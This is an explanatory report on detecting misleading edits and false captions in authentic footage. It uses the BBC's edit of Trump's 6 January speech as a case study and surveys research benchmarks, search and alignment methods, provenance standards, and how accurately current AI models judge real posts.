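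The unsupported claim clearly matters, because the film showed the violence at the Capitol straight after the clip. The edit therefore fails the test.

The BBC conceded much the same point. Its published correction, quoted in informitv's *BBC apologises to President Trump* (2025), accepted that the edit "unintentionally created the impression" of a single continuous section, which gave the "mistaken impression" that Trump had directly called for violent action. The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, apologised in a letter to the White House, but the BBC refused to pay compensation, according to Michigan Public's *BBC apologizes for edit of Trump speech* (2025). DW reported that the BBC would not show the programme again in that form. The BBC has always denied that it defamed Trump.

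Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee, called the edit "completely misleading" in a leaked memo quoted in McGraw Hill's *Trump Threatening to Sue the BBC for $1 Billion* (2025). He asked why anyone should trust the BBC if its journalists could make people "say" things they had never said.

The best defence of the edit is that, although it joined separate parts of a 70-minute speech, it preserved the speech's effect. The BBC motion cites Shah's explanation that the edit was meant to convey the speech's message, so that viewers could understand how Trump's supporters had received it. The motion adds that more than 100 defendants charged over 6 January told courts they had taken Trump's remarks as a call to action. Inforrm's *Trump v BBC a 10 billion total loser and a SLAPP* (2025), a legal commentary, predicts that the BBC will argue that condensing the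 speech did not materially alter its "sting". It also notes that in 2022 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, found it plausible that the speech had incited imminent violence.

Some of what the film left out would have supported the BBC's version. Soon after mentioning the Capitol, Trump told the crowd, "You have to show strength," a line the film omitted, according to KTVU's *Judge limits BBC from relitigating Jan. 6 in Trump lawsuit* (2026). The end of the speech helps the BBC even more. In the transcript published by the Associated Press, Trump followed "fight like hell" by again telling the crowd to walk to the Capitol, this time to give weak Republicans the boldness to "take back our country". Everything after "fight like hell" took less than a minute and a half, so an unbroken excerpt from the end of the speech would have put the fighting and the walk close together. The 54-minute gap therefore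 exaggerates how far apart the two ideas were.

Even so, the defence does not justify the edit. In the closing passage, Trump said the walk was meant to embolden Republicans in Congress, and he did not tell anyone to fight when they got there. The defendants' statements are evidence of how some supporters understood the speech, and a documentary could report them as such, but they do not show that Trump made the statement viewers heard. Treating the splice as a fair summary amounts to the "rational interpretation" argument that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected for quotations. The BBC could have aired the ending uncut, or shown a visible break between the excerpts, and then let its interviewees argue that the speech was incitement.

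The lawyers have disagreed about what to compare. At a hearing in July 2026, KTVU reports, Trump's lawyer argued that only the words spoken and the words broadcast mattered. The BBC wanted to examine how people had understood the speech. Magistrate Judge Enjoliqué Lett allowed evidence about people's impressions of it but not a retrial of the riot. The BBC's approach fits the two-list test, because the second list is what people would conclude from the full speech. If most ordinary viewers of all 70 minutes concluded that Trump had told the crowd to fight at the Capitol, the edit would have changed little. But the people who stormed the building are not a representative sample of such viewers, so showing each version to a separate group would be better evidence.

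No court has yet decided whether the BBC defamed Trump. On 10 November 2026, Judge Jeffrey Kuntz allowed the defamation claim to proceed without ruling on its merits and dismissed a separate claim under a Florida law on unfair business practices, according to ABC News' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026). *BBC Loses Long-Shot Appeal to Throw Out Trump Defamation Lawsuit* (Jergler, 2026) quotes Kuntz as saying that, unlike in Trump's suits against other news organisations, here "the news entity created the story". It also reports that on 1 December a federal appeals court refused to order Kuntz to throw the case out. The panel gave no written opinion, and courts grant such orders only for clear errors that would cause irreparable harm, so the refusal is little evidence of who will win. An AI system could reasonably call the edit misleading today, but it would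 be wrong to say that a court had found it defamatory.

### Whether fact-checkers turn interpretations into facts

The dispute over Trump's speech illustrates a concern that Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler raised in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013). They argued that fact-checkers assume political facts are unambiguous, so that a politician who contradicts the checker's version must be wrong or lying. In their view, much of politics is open to several reasonable interpretations, even when people are making claims about evidence. They also criticised fact-checkers for choosing which statements to examine without a sound sampling method. Another criticism was that fact-checkers split one statement into several facts, or merge several into one, and that this choice can determine the rating. They also objected to rating claims about causes and the future, which nobody can simply look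 up.

The complaint about splitting applies to edited footage. A checker who divided the Panorama clip into phrases would find that Trump said each one and could rate the clip accurate. The false claim appears only when the checker considers the phrases together. The two-list test deals with this by requiring the checker to list what a viewer would infer from the whole clip, but someone still has to decide what that inference is.

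Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from outlets that did not fact-check regularly or consistently, and had then generalised from anecdotes to the whole field. A study in the same article found that fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another. Amazeen concluded that fact-checking remains useful as long as politicians and others engage in unambiguous deception. Uscinski published a rejoinder that year calling the field's epistemology "still naïve". Consistency does not prove accuracy, since checkers with the same assumptions could make the same mistakes. Later studies of agreement between fact-checkers have also had mixed results.

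Amazeen's position is stronger on what a recording contains. Whether Trump said "And we fight" straight after promising to join the walk is a matter of fact that anyone with the full video can check. Uscinski and Butler's warning applies much more strongly to whether the speech incited the riot, which depends on causes, intentions and the meaning of "fight". An AI system should not treat its verdict on the edit as a verdict on that larger dispute. The edit made it look as if Trump told the crowd to fight at the Capitol, but it does not follow that he did not incite the riot.

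### Whether intent should count

Trump's complaint describes the edit as intentional and malicious, while the BBC calls it an unintentional error of judgement. The difference is important in US defamation law because a public official has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. In its motion, the BBC argues that where the alleged falsehood is only implied, the official must also show that the publisher intended the defamatory meaning, or knew of it and was reckless about it.

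Proving any of this requires evidence from outside the film. Trump alleges that people inside the BBC raised concerns before the broadcast and were ignored by the BBC. In a passage quoted by Turley, Kuntz reasoned that the BBC's handling of earlier items about Trump could be relevant to recklessness, although Trump had not alleged that the documentary's makers were involved in those items. Kuntz was deciding only whether the allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue. The two sides are still gathering evidence, and ABC News reports that another judge ordered Trump to give sworn testimony by 11 December.

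An AI system looking at a clip has no evidence of the editor's intent, and it doesn't need any to decide whether the clip misleads. People often mislead by accident, and a viewer who does not know about the splice ends up with the same false belief whether or not the editor meant to cause it. Intent is relevant to blame and perhaps to penalties. A platform might reasonably treat someone who posts a bad edit once differently from someone who keeps posting it after a correction. It is better to keep intent out of the verdict and mention it only when there is separate evidence, such as an admission or an internal message. Many readers will take "doctored" or "deceptive" as an accusation, so "misleading" is safer when only the effect is known.

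In *Seeing Through Deception*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether models can recognise intent. They built a test called DeceptionDecoded from 2,000 genuine news items, each with a photograph, a caption and a trustworthy article. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play honest and malicious news creators, each with a stated aim and a plan for achieving it. These simulated creators changed either the caption or the image, producing 12,000 items. The changes included subtle distortions, significant distortions, and honest rewordings or reconstructions. The half of the test with altered captions is closer to the problem of authentic footage, because it kept the original photographs, while the altered images were AI-generated.

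The researchers gave 14 vision-language models the image, the caption and the article, and asked whether the item was misleading. These are some of the results for altered captions when the researchers told the models to look for inconsistencies.

| Model | Subtly misleading captions caught | Significantly misleading captions caught | Honest captions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.5% | 94.6% | 78.0% |
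| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 93.3% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 45.9% | 95.7% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro caught more of the subtle distortions than any other model in the table, but it wrongly flagged 22% of honest captions. LLaVA, a small open model, wrongly flagged none because it labelled every caption honest. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. The gap between detecting subtle and significant distortions is more likely to persist, because people also find slight changes of emphasis harder to judge.

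The labels in DeceptionDecoded record the intentions assigned to simulated creators, but the main human check was about the effect on readers. Three graduate students compared 240 of the new items with the originals and judged whether each could plausibly mislead an average reader. Their combined answers matched the labels for 99.2% of the altered captions and 89.2% of the altered images. They would have given the same answer for an honest mistake with the same wording. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model can spot a misleading item when it has a reliable account to compare it with, which is close to what the two-list test requires. A separate task came closer to testing for motive, by asking which areas of society the creator hoped to influence. The best model averaged 75.2% for misleading captions and 55.1% for misleading images, on a score where 100% is perfect and both wrong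 and missing answers are penalised.

Hints in the prompt also easily swayed the models, even though their instructions were to rely on the visual and written evidence. When the prompt suggested that the news was reliable, GPT-4o's accuracy on misleading items fell from 71.1% to 29.3%. When the prompt suggested intentional distortion, its accuracy on honest items fell from 82.3% to 61.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model, accepted 95.9% of honest items without a hint but only 3.4% after the hint of distortion. A user who asks a chatbot "why did they doctor this video?" gives a similar hint, so a system should probably build its two lists before it considers what the user suspects.

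GPT-4o also caught far more of the subtly misleading captions when it had the reference article: 70.2%, compared with 21.8% when it had only the photograph and the caption. Social media posts rarely come with a reliable account of the event, so a system usually has to find one.

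## Finding the original recording and its context

Watching a clip more closely often doesn't help, because a skilled edit can look exactly like an honest one. For EVID-Bench, a set of 222 misleading videos, some with AI-generated material, Yu and colleagues had nine professional editors cut real footage to tell false stories. The researchers kept an edited video only if GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both accepted the false story after viewing it. Two detectors for AI-generated images didn't solve the problem either. With scores averaged across frames, they flagged almost none of the 222 videos. When one suspicious frame was enough to flag a video, they also flagged 55.0% and 78.3% of a set of genuine videos.

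A system therefore has to look for another record of the same event.

### The search, step by step

The system first extracts still frames and a timestamped transcript. On EVID-Bench, GPT-5.5 and Qwen-3.5-Plus both did best with 64 frames per video. With 32 they missed events, and with 128 trivial differences could distract them. The most useful details are those a search engine can find, such as a name on a building, a broadcaster's logo or an unusual phrase.

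The next step is to look for earlier copies. Reverse image search finds web pages that contain a given picture or a similar one. It suits the fire video, which nobody edited, but it did poorly on EVID-Bench. Google Lens found only 26% of the source videos, even though the researchers gave it 16 frames from each video and checked up to 160 links. The best text search found 60% while examining at most six candidate videos.

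A text search for "Marseille warehouse fire tonight" will mostly find other copies of the false post. Yu and colleagues therefore had models identify which details in a video were likely to be genuine and search for those. For the fire, that might be the company name on the warehouse.

An earlier copy of a video can disprove its caption, since footage posted three weeks ago cannot show a fire tonight. If a search finds no earlier copy, the caption is still unconfirmed. The video may be new, or the search may have missed the original. The oldest copy found could also have a false caption.

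The system therefore has to establish the date and place separately. A Porto newspaper's report of a warehouse fire would establish both only if it was clearly about the same fire, for example because it included a photograph of the same roofline.

For a speech, the system must then get the full recording, perhaps from the council's archive or a broadcaster. Even an official recording may be out of order. McCammon (2025) warns in *TimeStampEval* that video archives of the US Congress may include replays of earlier proceedings.

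The last step is to compare the clip with the original, and the systems tested in EVID-Bench most often went wrong here. They would find the right source but describe the wrong difference, for example by mistaking a reordered story for a subtitle error. They also tended to stop searching once they had a matching source, before working out what the edit changed. GPT-5.5 did best, but it fully explained only 43.24% of all the videos and 60% of those that misled by leaving something out.

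### Aligning a clip with the full speech

Comparing transcripts is a more reliable way to examine an edited speech because it reduces much of the problem to matching words. The system first has to find the right passage. McCammon tested this step on a 2,800-sentence transcript from the US Congress, using quotations whose wording differed slightly from the transcript. A simple text-matching program picked out a short passage, and a language model then checked it. Depending on the model, this method was 4 to 50 percentage points more accurate than giving the model the whole transcript, and it cost about a tenth as much per correct answer.

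A system also has to recognise when a quotation is absent from a speech, since the words may come from another one. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 95 to 100% of the time in McCammon's tests. But a search for the whole sentence in the pension clip should also find nothing, because the minister never said "people who cheat the pension system deserve our thanks". The system has to search for shorter phrases to find both halves of the sentence.

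It can then number the words in the full transcript and record the position of each word in the clip. If *p(i)* is the position of the clip's *i*-th word, there are three possibilities for the next word:

- *p(i+1) = p(i) + 1*: the speaker said the two words together.
- *p(i+1) > p(i) + 1*: someone cut the words in between.
- *p(i+1) ≤ p(i)*: someone moved or repeated a passage.

With invented word positions, the two speeches come out like this.

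| Clip | Positions in the full transcript | What the alignment exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic speech | 2,001–2,006 | No internal cut, but words 2,007–2,020 say the clinic will close only after the new one opens |
| Pension speech | 301–306, then 2,257–2,259 | A cut of 1,950 words, from "cost all of us money" to "nurses who worked through the winter" |

A program that looked only for jumps would pass the clinic speech, because its six words are consecutive. The program also has to check what comes just before the first word and just after the last. In the Panorama clip, the positions would first go backwards, where the BBC swapped two phrases, and then jump forward by about 54 minutes. The alignment would flag both changes, although only the second was misleading. Alignment finds the missing words, but the system still needs the two-list test to decide whether they matter.

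Most alignment programs look for the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, which works badly when someone has moved a passage. *LAQuer* (2025), a method for tracing generated text back to its sources, handles moved passages by making a new sequence from the unmatched words. It aligned every content word in 88% of its examples.

A mismatch between a clip and the official transcript doesn't always mean the clip was edited. *ParCzech4Speech* (2025) aligned software transcripts of Czech parliamentary speeches with the official record. Of 27.8 million matched words, 25.2 million were identical, so more than 9% differed even though nobody was trying to mislead. Part of the reason is that official transcribers tidy up what people say to make the text easy to read (Ljubešić et al., 2024, *The ParlaSpeech Collection of Automatically Generated Speech and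 Text Datasets*). Running the same speech-recognition software on the clip and the full recording is therefore better than relying on the official minutes.

Small differences still need checking. *Point to the Hidden* (2023), a paper on detecting audio splices, gives the example of deleting "not" from "I do not agree". A system that dismissed one-word gaps as transcription errors would miss this edit, so systems should compare the sound at each gap. Timestamps can also reveal that an editor removed a long pause or some laughter, or slowed the clip so that every word lasts longer.

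Even without the full recording, the clip's sound may contain traces of a splice. *Partially Edited Audio* (2026) lists breaks at the join and mismatches in the background noise or in the faint hum from the electricity supply. Compression, such as saving the clip as an MP3, can hide these traces.

### From matching captions to recovering context

Early research on miscaptioned images tested only whether a picture matched its caption. Much of it used NewsCLIPpings, a dataset of captioned news photographs. The false examples were made automatically by replacing a story's photograph with one from a similar story.

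*SNIFFER* (Qi, Yan and colleagues, 2024) added a search to the comparison of caption and picture. It also checks the caption against text from web pages where the picture has appeared, then combines the two results. A table in *HiEAG* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on NewsCLIPpings of 66.0% for CLIP, a general model for matching images with text, 88.4% for SNIFFER, and 89.9% for the newer HiEAG system.

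These scores did not carry over to real cases. Tonglet and colleagues tested SNIFFER and their own system, COVE, on 624 images from professional fact checks, each with one false and one accurate caption. SNIFFER's accuracy fell to 56.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Unlike a matching system, COVE reconstructs a picture's context before it judges the caption. It gathers web captions, related Wikipedia entries and automatic descriptions of the image. A language model uses these to fill in seven items: the source, date, place, people, objects, event and reason for taking the picture. COVE then looks for facts that could fill gaps in the date or place, and compares the caption with the result.

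| System | False captions caught | Accurate captions accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIFFER | 26.1% | 86.4% | 56.3% |
| COVE with the context it found | 83.3% | 33.0% | 58.2% |
| COVE given the true context | 92.1% | 99.7% | 95.9% |

COVE's overall accuracy was barely better than SNIFFER's, and it wrongly rejected two-thirds of the accurate captions. But the same language model was nearly always right when the researchers gave it the true context, which suggests that finding the context is much harder than using it. The 92.1% score is better evidence of this than the 99.7% score on accurate captions, which is inflated because the researchers had GPT-4 write those captions from the same context.

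People can also reuse the recovered context when someone posts the picture with a new false caption. Tonglet and colleagues asked six students to judge new captions for pictures that the systems had already examined. Accuracy rose from 34.4% to 85.6% for students who saw COVE's reconstructed context, and from 38.9% to 60.0% for those who saw SNIFFER's explanation of the error in the old caption.

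COVE depends heavily on web pages that contain the picture. Without them, its score for dates on a NewsCLIPpings sample fell from 48.2% to 9.6%. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where reverse image search finds no such pages, as happened with 172 of the same 624 fact-checked images. It searches up to 88,859 news articles for ones about a similar scene and uses their dates and places as clues.

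For those 172 images, a vision-language model given NewsRECON's articles beat COVE by more than 8 points on a combined date and place score that gives credit for near misses. On a separate set of New York Times photographs, the same combination named the exact place 35.5% of the time and the exact date only 4.8% of the time. That might be enough to show that a photograph comes from the wrong country, but it is rarely enough to tell whether a protest took place this week or last week.

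Irrelevant articles can also make a model's answers worse. In a sample of 50 photographs, NewsRECON's articles corrected the model's answer on location in five cases and turned a correct answer into a wrong one in six. The articles still improved the results on the full test set.

### How EviScene investigates an image

The systems described so far mostly follow a fixed sequence. *EVISCENE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes an agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. The agent receives a still image with no separate caption and must use outside evidence to label the situation shown as "supported" or "refuted".

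At each turn the model writes a short note on what the latest result established, which fact is still unresolved and what to do next. It then uses one tool, and the result goes into a history that it rereads before the next turn. The tools let it read text in the image, zoom in, search the web, run a reverse image search, open pages and compare the image with another. It can take up to 24 actions. The researchers blocked fact-checking sites so that it couldn't copy a published verdict.

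Suppose EviScene receives a frame of the Porto fire with "Marseille tonight" printed across it. It might read the text, search for a fire in Marseille and find nothing relevant. A reverse image search might then lead to a Porto newspaper, and the agent would open the article and compare the building shown there with the one in the frame. Under its instructions, search results are only leads until the agent has inspected them, and an empty search does not prove an image false. Finally, the model gives a verdict and cites the observations behind it.

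The researchers used two stages to train a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to do this. In the first, it learned to imitate 4,872 successful investigations by a much larger Qwen model. The training gave double weight to tool calls and final reports, and none to the text that the tools returned, since the model does not have to write that text.

In the second stage, the small model ran its own investigations, and Gemini 3.7 Flash looked for the earliest mistake the small model could have recovered from. Gemini wrote a hint about what to check without giving away the answer, and a frozen copy of the small model continued from that point with the hint. If the copy corrected the mistake and reached a correct, well-supported verdict, the researchers trained the small model to make the same choice without the hint.

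They tested the agents on 1,527 images from their EviLens benchmark, 377 supported and 1,150 refuted, using two main measures:

- Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported images that a system accepts and the share of refuted images that it rejects. A system that rejected everything would be right on 75% of these images but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.
- The Strict Evidence Sufficiency Rate is the share of all answers that have both a correct verdict and enough evidence for the decisive fact.

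| System | Balanced accuracy | Supported images accepted | Refuted images rejected | Correct with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 75.87% | 79.58% | 72.17% | 3.67% |
| GPT-5.5 with EviScene's tools | 78.13% | 83.82% | 72.43% | 50.49% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with tools | 81.57% | 84.35% | 78.78% | 42.89% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with tools, before training | 72.34% | 51.19% | 93.48% | 42.89% |
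| Qwen3.5-9B with tools, after training | 79.05% | 80.11% | 78.00% | 52.26% |

Searching made GPT-5.5 only slightly more likely to be right, but far more likely to support its verdict with good evidence. This matters for community notes and chatbot replies because readers need evidence to check a verdict. Even with search tools, about a third of GPT-5.5's correct verdicts lacked sufficient evidence, so a system could give the right answer but cite a page that doesn't establish it.

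Training made the small Qwen model much less likely to reject a supported image, but also led to more misses. Nearly all the improvement in balanced accuracy came from the first stage, and the hints added only 0.24 points. Web search was the most valuable tool for evidence. Without it, the trained model's evidence score fell from 52.26% to 35.89%.

These results are only indirect evidence about authentic footage. The researchers generated 1,238 of the 1,527 test images with AI and collected only 289 from the web. The trained model did about equally well on both groups, which is reassuring, but the test included no videos. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded the answers, which could favour the trained Qwen model because Gemini had helped to select its training examples. EviScene has to choose between "supported" and "refuted" even when it finds nothing, so the test gives no credit for abstaining.

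### What provenance records add

A provenance record could make much of this searching unnecessary. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. According to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026), a C2PA record can show which camera took a picture, which software changed it and whether anyone used AI tools. With Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, the camera signs a photograph when it is taken, and compatible software can add later edits to the record. Sony's system can also check that the camera was pointing at a real, three-dimensional subject, not a picture on a screen.

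A record of a crop or trim would show that a fuller version exists, so if the mayor's clip had one, the system would know to look for the rest of the speech. But the signature covers only the file, so anyone can write a new caption above it. Footage of the Porto fire could have a flawless record and still appear under the caption "Marseille tonight". The record would expose the false caption only if it included the time or place of recording.

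Records are also easy to lose. A screen recording creates a new file without the original's record, and a platform may drop the record when it processes an upload. No reliable published figure seems to exist for how often records survive uploading to social media. A missing record should therefore not count for or against a clip.

*MerkleSpeech* (2026) hides an identifying watermark in each two-second chunk of speech. In tests where editors inserted, removed or swapped whole chunks, the system located every change, but according to the paper, the design guaranteed this result. The system cannot locate an edit more precisely than two seconds, so it might show that someone had tampered with "I do not agree" without showing which word they had removed. It also works only if someone added the watermark before the edit.

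Adoption is still patchy. Stout, in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, reports that Sony opened its C2PA-based checks to individual photographers in December 2026, but they need a paid licence. The service covers only still photographs, so it would not help with any of the clips discussed above. Kodera (2026), writing in Japanese for ITmedia News, reports that broadcasters in Japan cannot yet carry C2PA records in their broadcast signal. Kodera also writes that people used to expect C2PA to expose fakes and now expect it to prove that real footage is real. That is a more realistic aim, since people who post misleading clips have no reason to keep the records.

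### When the search fails

Sometimes the system can't find an earlier copy. The original may be on someone's phone or in a private group chat, and a small council may not record its meetings. The system can then say what it searched for and abstain from a verdict.

Breaking news is harder to check because genuine new footage has no earlier copies. In the first minutes after a fire in Marseille, a search might return only the post itself. A system that took this as a sign of deception would wrongly flag eyewitness video just when people most needed it. The system would do better to withhold judgment and search again a few hours later, when local reporters and the fire service have had time to publish.

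Another common mistake is to match a clip to similar footage from a different day. Protests fill the same squares every year, and politicians give similar speeches from the same podium. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent had to distinguish a museum's opening from an earlier stage of its construction. The AI program that dated MSNBC's Boston protest video to 2017 may have made this mistake. To avoid it, a system needs a detail that ties the source to that particular event, such as the same person in the same position or a banner with the date on it.

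Search results can also repeat the false claim. If a hundred accounts copy "Marseille tonight", a system that counts pages will find plenty of apparent support. Tonglet and colleagues acknowledge that COVE does not filter out unreliable web captions. When they limited it to trusted sites, its performance fell slightly, presumably because this also removed useful pages. A system should count copies of a caption as one source and look for someone who was there or who checked independently.

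Adding more evidence doesn't always help either. *CMIE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant search results reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on miscaptioned images. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) tested four models with reliable written evidence about a claim, then added a picture found by search. All four became less accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 64.2% to 63.0%, but Llama 3.2's fell from 49.6% to 41.2%. A system should therefore discard a result that doesn't bear on the open question, even if it shows the right city or politician.

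## How accurately current AI systems judge real footage

VERITAS, the source of the four-score scheme described earlier, is also the broadest published test of AI systems on real posts. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, the best systems categorized about nine in ten claims correctly. Several others were far more likely to reject a sound claim than to accept a faulty one. Public chatbots have also wrongly rejected genuine news photographs.

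### How the test works

Rothermel and colleagues started with about 398,000 fact checks from January 2016 to March 2026 and kept those from members of two professional fact-checking networks. They then looked for the original post behind each article, because a fact-checker's copy of a picture often has annotations. They discarded more than half of the articles because they could not recover the post. Language models rewrote each remaining claim as a short, self-contained statement and converted the fact-checker's rating into VERITAS scores.

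The finished set has 25,000 claims from 104 organisations, in 54 languages, with 8,692 images and 5,334 videos. Each quarter since the start of 2020 contributes 1,000 claims, half of them sound and half faulty. Systems with search could run up to five searches per claim, but the tool hid any page dated after the claim. This kept systems from finding the fact check and put them in roughly the position of a chatbot asked about a new post.

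The main measure is the mean squared error. For each claim, the researchers take the difference between the system's integrity score and the correct one and square it, then average the results. The correct score for the Porto fire captioned "Marseille tonight" is −1, so different answers would cost:

- −2/3 (fairly sure that the post is faulty): (1/3)² ≈ 0.11
- 0 (abstention): 1² = 1
- +1 (certain that the post is sound): 2² = 4

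A system that reverses one verdict and gets 21 others exactly right has an error of 4 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.18. One that always abstains has an error of about 1. Rothermel and colleagues consider 0.1 a reasonable threshold for acceptable fact-checking, equivalent to one reversed verdict in 40.

### Results for the first quarter of 2026

The table gives the errors of the general-purpose models when they could search the web. Lower numbers are better, except in the last column, which gives the share of claims that each model correctly sorted into sound, faulty or "not enough information".

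| Model | All claims | With images | With videos | Sound claims | Faulty claims | Right category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.183 | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.161 | 0.202 | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.275 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.371 | 0.173 | 90.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 0.318 | 0.263 | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.240 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.353 | 0.271 | 0.437 | 0.544 | 0.166 | 77.1% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.360 | 0.328 | 0.429 | 0.277 | 0.438 | 87.2% |
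| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.388 | 0.335 | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.132 | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.841 | 1.141 | 0.702 | 1.362 | 0.333 | 59.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.863 | 0.934 | 0.904 | 1.032 | 0.707 | 50.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error, equivalent to reversing about one verdict in 22 and getting the rest right. It actually put roughly one claim in ten in the wrong category. If all of those had been complete reversals, its error would have been above 0.4, so many of its mistakes must have been milder, such as abstaining when the evidence was good enough for a verdict. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right category slightly more often, but its error was 50% higher because it was more confident when it was wrong.

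Search helped every model in the table except GPT-4o. Claude's error without search was 0.453. Two specialised fact-checking systems, DEFAME and Loki, did not improve on the plain models. DEFAME had an error of 0.282 when it used Claude. Loki had an error of 1.638 with the same model, which is worse than if it had abstained on every claim.

Six of the eight models did worst on claims with videos. The shortage of frames is probably part of the reason, but the two Gemini models processed the videos directly and also did worst on them. Even a model that watches every frame of the clinic speech has to look outside the clip for the sentence that the editor cut.

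These figures cover all kinds of claims, including text-only claims and AI-generated pictures, so they are not error rates for authentic footage. They also give little evidence of how well AI systems judge clips like the clinic speech, because so few of the claims mislead only by leaving out context.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since these tests, so the table probably understates what the best systems can do now. Rothermel and colleagues have promised new claims every quarter through at least 2028, but no results for a later quarter seem to have appeared.

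### The lean towards suspicion

Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 0.643 on sound claims and 0.132 on faulty ones. If every error were a complete reversal, the model would have rejected about one sound claim in six and accepted about one faulty claim in 30.

This imbalance matters more on a social network than in the benchmark, where half the claims are faulty. Suppose a moderator with those error rates examines 1,000 posts, 100 of them misleading. It would catch about 97 of the misleading posts but also flag about 145 of the 900 honest ones, so most of the posts it flagged would be honest.

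Not all models lean this way. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 both had larger errors on faulty claims than on sound ones. The lean can also depend on the procedure around the model. When Claude worked inside DEFAME, its error rose from 0.161 to 0.440 on sound claims and fell from 0.202 to 0.123 on faulty ones.

Older models varied just as much. In *Drifting Away from Truth*, Li, Wu and colleagues tested several on 4,000 unaltered news photographs, half of them paired with a caption from a different story. GPT-4o-mini rejected 24.4% of the matching pairs and accepted 8.9% of the mismatched ones. Qwen-VL rejected only 8.9% of the matching pairs but accepted 43.7% of the mismatched ones. Anyone choosing a model for moderation should therefore check false alarms and misses separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide a bias in either direction.

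### How far to trust the benchmark

The four language models that scored the VERITAS claims relied on fact-checkers' articles and did not reinvestigate the claims. Their close agreement with human annotators is good evidence that they converted the articles into scores correctly, but not that the articles are right. A system that repeated a fact-checker's mistake would still get a full score.

Three of the models that helped set this quarter's answers by scoring the claims, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, also took the test. There is little sign that this gave them an advantage, since they came fourth, sixth and last.

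More seriously, Rothermel and colleagues discarded claims on which the four models strongly disagreed. This removed 0.9% of the original claims at the scoring stage and 9.9% of the rewritten ones. It makes the answers more reliable but also removes some of the hardest cases. This step might remove a claim like the clinic speech, on which competent judges could reasonably disagree.

The sound claims are also unlike ordinary honest posts. Fact-checkers mostly examine claims they suspect are false, and only about 0.3% of the fact checks led to a sound claim. To balance the test, the researchers had language models correct faulty claims and keep the pictures. The claim about the Porto fire, for example, would become something like "This video shows a warehouse fire in Porto". These pictures have already circulated with a false caption, so a search may return many copies of the false story. Systems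 might therefore raise fewer false alarms on ordinary honest posts.

The rewriting could also have left clues in the wording. To check, the researchers compared the models' errors on 147 original sound claims and 300 rewritten ones. GPT-5.2's error was 0.577 on the originals and 0.460 on the rewrites, which suggests the rewrites were somewhat easier for it. Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both, with errors of 0.264 and 0.270.

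Another concern is that a model's training data may already contain the answer. Without search, the average error in VERITAS rose from roughly 0.6 to more than 0.8 for claims dated after the models' training data ended. The VERITAS researchers therefore add new claims, but a new claim can still concern old facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers collected 901 English claims from the last quarter of 2025, using a method similar to VERITAS's, and asked six models to write a fact-checking article about each one from memory. They compared the evidence in those articles with the evidence human fact-checkers had used.

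The two sets of evidence overlapped heavily for 17.09% to 29.30% of the claims, depending on the model. These figures are approximate because the automatic comparisons matched human judgements only about 76% to 82% of the time. Prior knowledge raised the models' scores by up to 11.34 points on macro-F1, a measure that balances misses against false alarms for each type of verdict and gives every type equal weight. All six models scored below 56% on claims that seemed to be outside every model's prior knowledge.

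Memorizing old hoaxes helps a model recognize them when someone posts them again. But a model that scores well on a benchmark this way may do much worse on footage of a fire from this evening, so a good score is weaker evidence of how well the model judges breaking news.

### Tests of public chatbots

Journalists have run smaller tests that are closer to what users do. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that the testers asked whether each picture was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 queries produced the correct place, date and photographer. The newest model, GPT-5, got all three right just over a quarter of the time.

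That standard is stricter than most verdicts require, since a chatbot can reject the claim "Marseille tonight" without knowing the photographer's name. More worryingly, every chatbot labelled at least one of the real photographs AI-generated, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten.

The chatbots' search method explains many of the errors. Most of them described the photograph in words and searched for that description instead of running a reverse image search, and the same description could fit many different scenes. A photograph of a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling, taken after an earthquake in Morocco, was misidentified as showing wartime Ukraine. Grok identified a picture of a flood in Valencia as Venice, partly because someone in it was wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt.

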